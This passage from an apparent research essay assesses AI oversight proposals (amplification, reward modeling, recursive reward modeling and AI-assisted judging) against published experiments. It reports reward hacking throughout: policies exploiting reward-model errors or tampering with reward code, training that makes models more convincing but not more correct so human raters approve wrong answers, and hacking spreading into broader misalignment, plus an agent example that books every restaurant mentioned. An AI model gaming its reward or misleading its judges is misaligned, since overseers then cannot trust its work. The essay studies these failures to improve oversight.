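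Mai and colleagues have to assume that good pieces will add up to a good whole, which they call part-to-complete generalization. Their own example shows how this could fail. An AI agent has to book a restaurant for a group by asking each person's preferences, finding a restaurant that suits everyone, and booking a table. Each piece is harmless, but the agent could combine them by booking a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and only then looking for one that suits everyone. Mai and colleagues say the assumption needs testing and report no experiments.

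In the 2018 version, a person combined the answers and made the value judgments at that step, so they could object to the extra bookings. The roadmap removes that person and relies on a verifier, although amplification was meant for tasks that nobody can check automatically. Mai and colleagues have kept decomposition but changed the core, and they say their proposal adds a new assumption.

### Whether reasoning models are amplification renamed

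A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers then train it on the results, and the improved model produces better chains of thought in the next round. This looks like amplification, with long thinking in place of a team of model copies. If the two were the same, amplification would be one of the most successful ideas in AI.

The best reason to doubt that amplification is distinct comes from the 2018 paper, in which Christiano and colleagues called their method very similar to Expert Iteration, the kind of training used for the game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaZero searches for better moves than it would have played without searching, then learns to play those moves directly. The key difference, they wrote, was that Expert Iteration has an external objective. The rules of Go determine who won, whereas in amplification only the person's way of dividing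 questions and combining answers determines what a good answer is. OpenAI announced amplification as a way to specify goals by demonstrating decompositions, "rather than by providing labeled data or a reward function."

Developers usually train reasoning models with such a reward. Mai and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, learned from a verifier that checked its solutions. By this criterion, reasoning models trained on checked answers are a form of Expert Iteration.

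Applying the removal test means checking whether a human's way of decomposing the question is still present. The absence of a live person does not settle this. Hubinger notes that a person need not always carry out the amplification step, and Christiano and colleagues expected that a sophisticated model might eventually take over even finding useful subquestions. A reasoning model has read so much human writing that it probably starts out dividing problems much as people do.

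The human way of decomposing questions is present at the start of a reasoning model's training, but training on checked answers does nothing to preserve it. This training reinforces any chain of thought that ends in the right answer, whether or not a person would have divided the problem that way or could follow the steps. In amplification, by contrast, a person's decisions continue to shape each round.

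Amplification also differs from an ordinary chain of thought in what the model sees. Each copy in amplification sees only its own subquestion, while a model writing a chain of thought sees the whole question and may decide on an answer before it writes the steps that supposedly lead to it. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* reports that when models had to answer simpler subquestions in separate contexts, their stated reasoning reflected their actual reasoning much better, though they lost some of the accuracy that a chain of thought provides. Amplification's structure therefore favors faithful reasoning in a way that ordinary reasoning models lack.

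Some reasoning models could still count as amplification. Suppose developers had a model divide questions in ways it had learned from people, then trained it on the combined answers without any checker. If the model kept improving by human standards, that would support amplification's core claims. If it improved only with a checker, the improvement would have come from the external objective.

### A verdict on amplification

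| Verdict | Evidence it needs | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Over several rounds, people's decompositions train a model to do a task they could not judge directly, and a later check shows it did well. | Toy tasks with a program in place of the person, and book summaries with a fixed division of the text |
| Absorbed | Another method relies on amplification's core claims, so refuting them would also undermine that method. | Decomposition survives in debate theory and in assistance for judges. Reasoning models keep the repeated training but take their goal from elsewhere. |
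| Stagnant | Researchers want to test the claims but an outside limit prevents them, and no rival is doing better. | Models that can answer subquestions are now widely available, and debate has a better experimental record. |
| Abandoned | Researchers could test the claims but have stopped doing so, without a result that refutes them. | Ought changed its task and then moved to other work, and recent papers mostly cite the idea. |

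Amplification's full training procedure is best described as abandoned, and parts of it as absorbed. Calling it stagnant would have been reasonable in 2018, when language models were too weak to help with most questions. That description is no longer reasonable, because a team could now have people decompose real tasks, train a model on the combined answers and repeat this several times. Nobody has refuted amplification's core claims, so a funder could reasonably pay for that experiment.

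### How reward modeling changed

Reward modeling has the opposite problem, since almost everyone who trains a language model uses something descended from it. The core claims of the 2018 version, from step two, are that a model can learn what people want and that judging how well a task was done is easier than doing it. The table lists the main versions and shows whether each one keeps these claims.

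| Version | Does the core survive? | New prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from preferences, 2017 | Yes, in an early form | People can teach goals they cannot write as a formula by comparing a small share of what the policy does. | Confirmed in Atari games and on simulated robots, including one that learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons |
| Human feedback for language models, from 2019 | Yes | The method carries over from games to writing. | Confirmed: in 2022 people preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to GPT-3, with 175 billion. |
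| AI-written critiques, from 2022 | Yes, with help for the judge | People who see critiques will find flaws they would otherwise miss. | Confirmed for summaries and computer code |
| AI feedback, from 2022 | Mostly, if the AI judge learned its standards from people | A model's verdicts can replace people's, even when the policy is more capable than the judge. | Accuracy rises at first, then the policy exploits the judge. |
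| Automatically checked rewards, widespread since 2024 | No | Training on problems with checkable answers produces better general problem-solving methods. | Confirmed in mathematics and programming |

The first three versions form a progressive series in Lakatos's sense, because each extended the claim to something researchers had not yet tried and the results supported it. Direct preference optimization, which step three compares with ordinary reward modeling, belongs with the second version because it changes only where the learned reward is stored.

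With AI feedback, a model does the judging instead of a person. The claim that a model can learn what people want still has to hold, because the AI judge must already have learned this to apply its instructions as intended. But the second claim now concerns the judge model, so whether it can judge a proof more easily than write one matters more than whether a person can.

Automatically checked rewards are a different idea from reward modeling. Christiano and colleagues sorted training signals into algorithmic ones, such as the rules of a game, human ones, and ones beyond human ability to provide. Reward modeling was an attempt to train models on tasks that have no algorithmic signal. A program that compares a model's final answer with an answer key is an algorithmic signal, since nobody has to model what people want. The success of these rewards in mathematics is therefore evidence for reinforcement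 learning, but little evidence about whether models can learn human intentions.

Even when the reward is correct, a model can earn it legitimately on every practice problem and still learn habits that do not carry over to new ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the gap between reward on practice problems and reward on new ones was larger with an automatic checker than with an AI judge.

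### Reward hacking as a standing anomaly

Reward hacking has a place in reward modeling similar to that of Mercury's orbit in Newtonian astronomy, an anomaly that astronomers tolerated for decades because their theory kept succeeding elsewhere. Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into reward gaming, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by changing the code. They thought a better reward model could in principle solve reward gaming, and mentioned games and simulated movement tasks in which training had gone well. Tampering might instead require more secure software and hardware.

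In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues worked out how reward gaming grows. They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimized against the small ones. Let d measure how far the optimized policy has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of a standard measure of distance between probability distributions). When they picked the highest-scoring of many sampled answers, the true score closely followed

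d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score rises to 2.5 at d = 5, then falls back to zero at d = 10, while the small model's score is still rising. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log d in place of the last d. The numbers α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so researchers could predict them for sizes they had not tried. That is real progress in understanding the anomaly, although the "truth" in these experiments was itself only a model.

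The DeepMind debate experiment measured the same problem in 2026 against known correct answers. The researchers scored how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, and defined reward hacking as a fall in that score during training. The score fell steadily under plain AI feedback and faster when they weakened the judge, which is a bad sign for a method meant to supervise models more capable than their judges.

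People can be misled too. In a 2025 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes per question to judge a model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback. Training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. After training, people approved wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming problems. They might have done better with more time, but raters in commercial training rarely have much time either.

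The DeepMind researchers also cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models that learn to hack rewards can become misaligned more broadly. If so, the anomaly may cause occasional wrong answers and also make the policy behave badly on tasks where its reward was accurate.

Researchers have tried to reduce reward hacking by penalizing the policy for moving far from its starting point, collecting fresh feedback to correct exploits as they appear, and using larger reward models, which have fewer errors to exploit. These repairs were expected to make hacking start later or grow more slowly, and they mostly have. None has stopped the policy from eventually finding errors if training continues. Delaying or slowing hacking is enough for tasks that people judge well, since developers can notice the decline and stop training. For tasks that people cannot judge, nobody would see when to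 stop, so reward modeling depends on giving the judge more help.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

Helping the judge is useful only if judging work is easier than doing it. The DeepMind experiment offers some evidence that it is. The judge's verdicts trained a policy that solved more of the mathematics problems than the judge could, so the judge must have recognized some correct solutions that it could not have produced. However, the policy had more potential than the judge from the start, and even a rough signal might have brought that out. Mathematical solutions are also unusually easy to check.

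Research is a harder case. Leike and colleagues gave the example of a system that runs experiments and writes a paper. They argued that assessing the paper would often be much easier than writing it, since peer reviewers routinely assess papers.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one at least two points above the other. Another researcher's scores agreed on which proposal was better an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models close to 50% included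 Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This and its overall score imply that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on those pairs.

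This result is bad news for anyone who wants to use AI judges to train AI safety researchers, but it is only partly relevant to whether judging is easier than doing.

Most importantly, the assumption concerns outcomes. A reviewer of a finished paper can look at the results, but a proposal describes research that nobody has done, so judging it means forecasting whether the work will succeed. Judging proposals could therefore be very hard even if judging papers were easy.

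The labels also record what researchers preferred, and nobody knows which proposals would have turned out better. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The 77% therefore describes a selected set of clear cases. For an average pair, human experts may not be much better judges than the models. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

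Finally, the assumption compares two abilities, and TASTE measures only one. A model that judges proposals poorly might be even worse at writing them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human researchers in four areas, including code generation and automated research. The AI proposals fell well short. In a blinded review, experts rated them closest to human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. The models were fairly good at finding the directions a community works on, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches.

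Current models are weak at both judging and writing research proposals, and the two studies' measures can't be converted into each other. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of judging, with 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. Its labels are closer to outcomes because they come from reviewers who had seen the finished papers, but they are still opinions.

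A direct test would give a group of people or models the same research question and the same amount of time. Some would write a proposal, and others would choose between two existing ones, written by equally capable authors so that the choosers don't benefit from better material. Researchers would then carry out all the proposals. If the chosen proposals did clearly better than the new ones, judging would be the easier way to get good research, at least for those people, questions and time limits. This would be expensive, but it would test the assumption much more directly than another set of preferences.

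### Whether anyone tried recursive reward modeling

In the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modeling, earlier policies help the user judge later ones. These assistants do more of the work over time, but the user still makes the final judgment in every round. AI feedback without a person is therefore a different procedure, even when an older model judges a newer one. Mai and colleagues say that recursive reward modeling removes people entirely after the first round, which contradicts the 2018 proposal.

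The book-summary experiment followed the proposal most closely. Models trained partly on human comparisons helped people judge longer summaries, and those judgments then provided feedback for the next level. But every level involved the same kind of task, and a person could check any summary by reading the book. The proposal was for tasks where the assistants do different, simpler jobs, such as checking a novel's grammar, and where nobody can easily check the whole.

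Work on critiques added a separate assistant to help people judge a model's output. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. In 2024 OpenAI used human feedback to train a critic that looked for bugs in code. For bugs that occurred naturally in AI-written code, people preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported problems that did not exist, though people working with it did so less often than the critic alone. Training this critic was one full step of recursive reward modeling, because it used reward modeling to produce an assistant that helps people judge another model. Both studies measured the quality of the judging, but neither trained several further generations of models on the assisted judgments.

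Good critics may also be hard to train. When the DeepMind researchers used correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge, the critic learned, but slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy and too rarely changed in response to critiques. A useful critique has to be correct and change the judge's verdict, and a recursive scheme needs both at every level.

Companies may now do more than they publish. Zeeb (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, writes that earlier OpenAI models supervised the training of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. Those models may have graded its answers or only watched for problems. Neither would be recursive reward modeling unless people also used the models' help to make their own judgments. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that researchers had discussed scalable oversight mostly in theory.

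Recursive reward modeling therefore continues as assisted evaluation, usually with a single level of assistance. Its main open question, whether errors accumulate over many levels, has hardly been studied. Suppose each level adds 3 percentage points of error to the judgments. The error reaches 30 points after ten levels if nothing corrects earlier mistakes, but it never exceeds 6 points if each level also removes half of the error it inherits. A single level cannot distinguish these cases, because the error is 3 points in both. After four levels the difference would be clear, with 12 points of error in the first case and about 5.6 in the second. Researchers could run a four-level test on tasks with known answers, as long as they hid the answers from the judges and gave the judges the same amount of time at every level.
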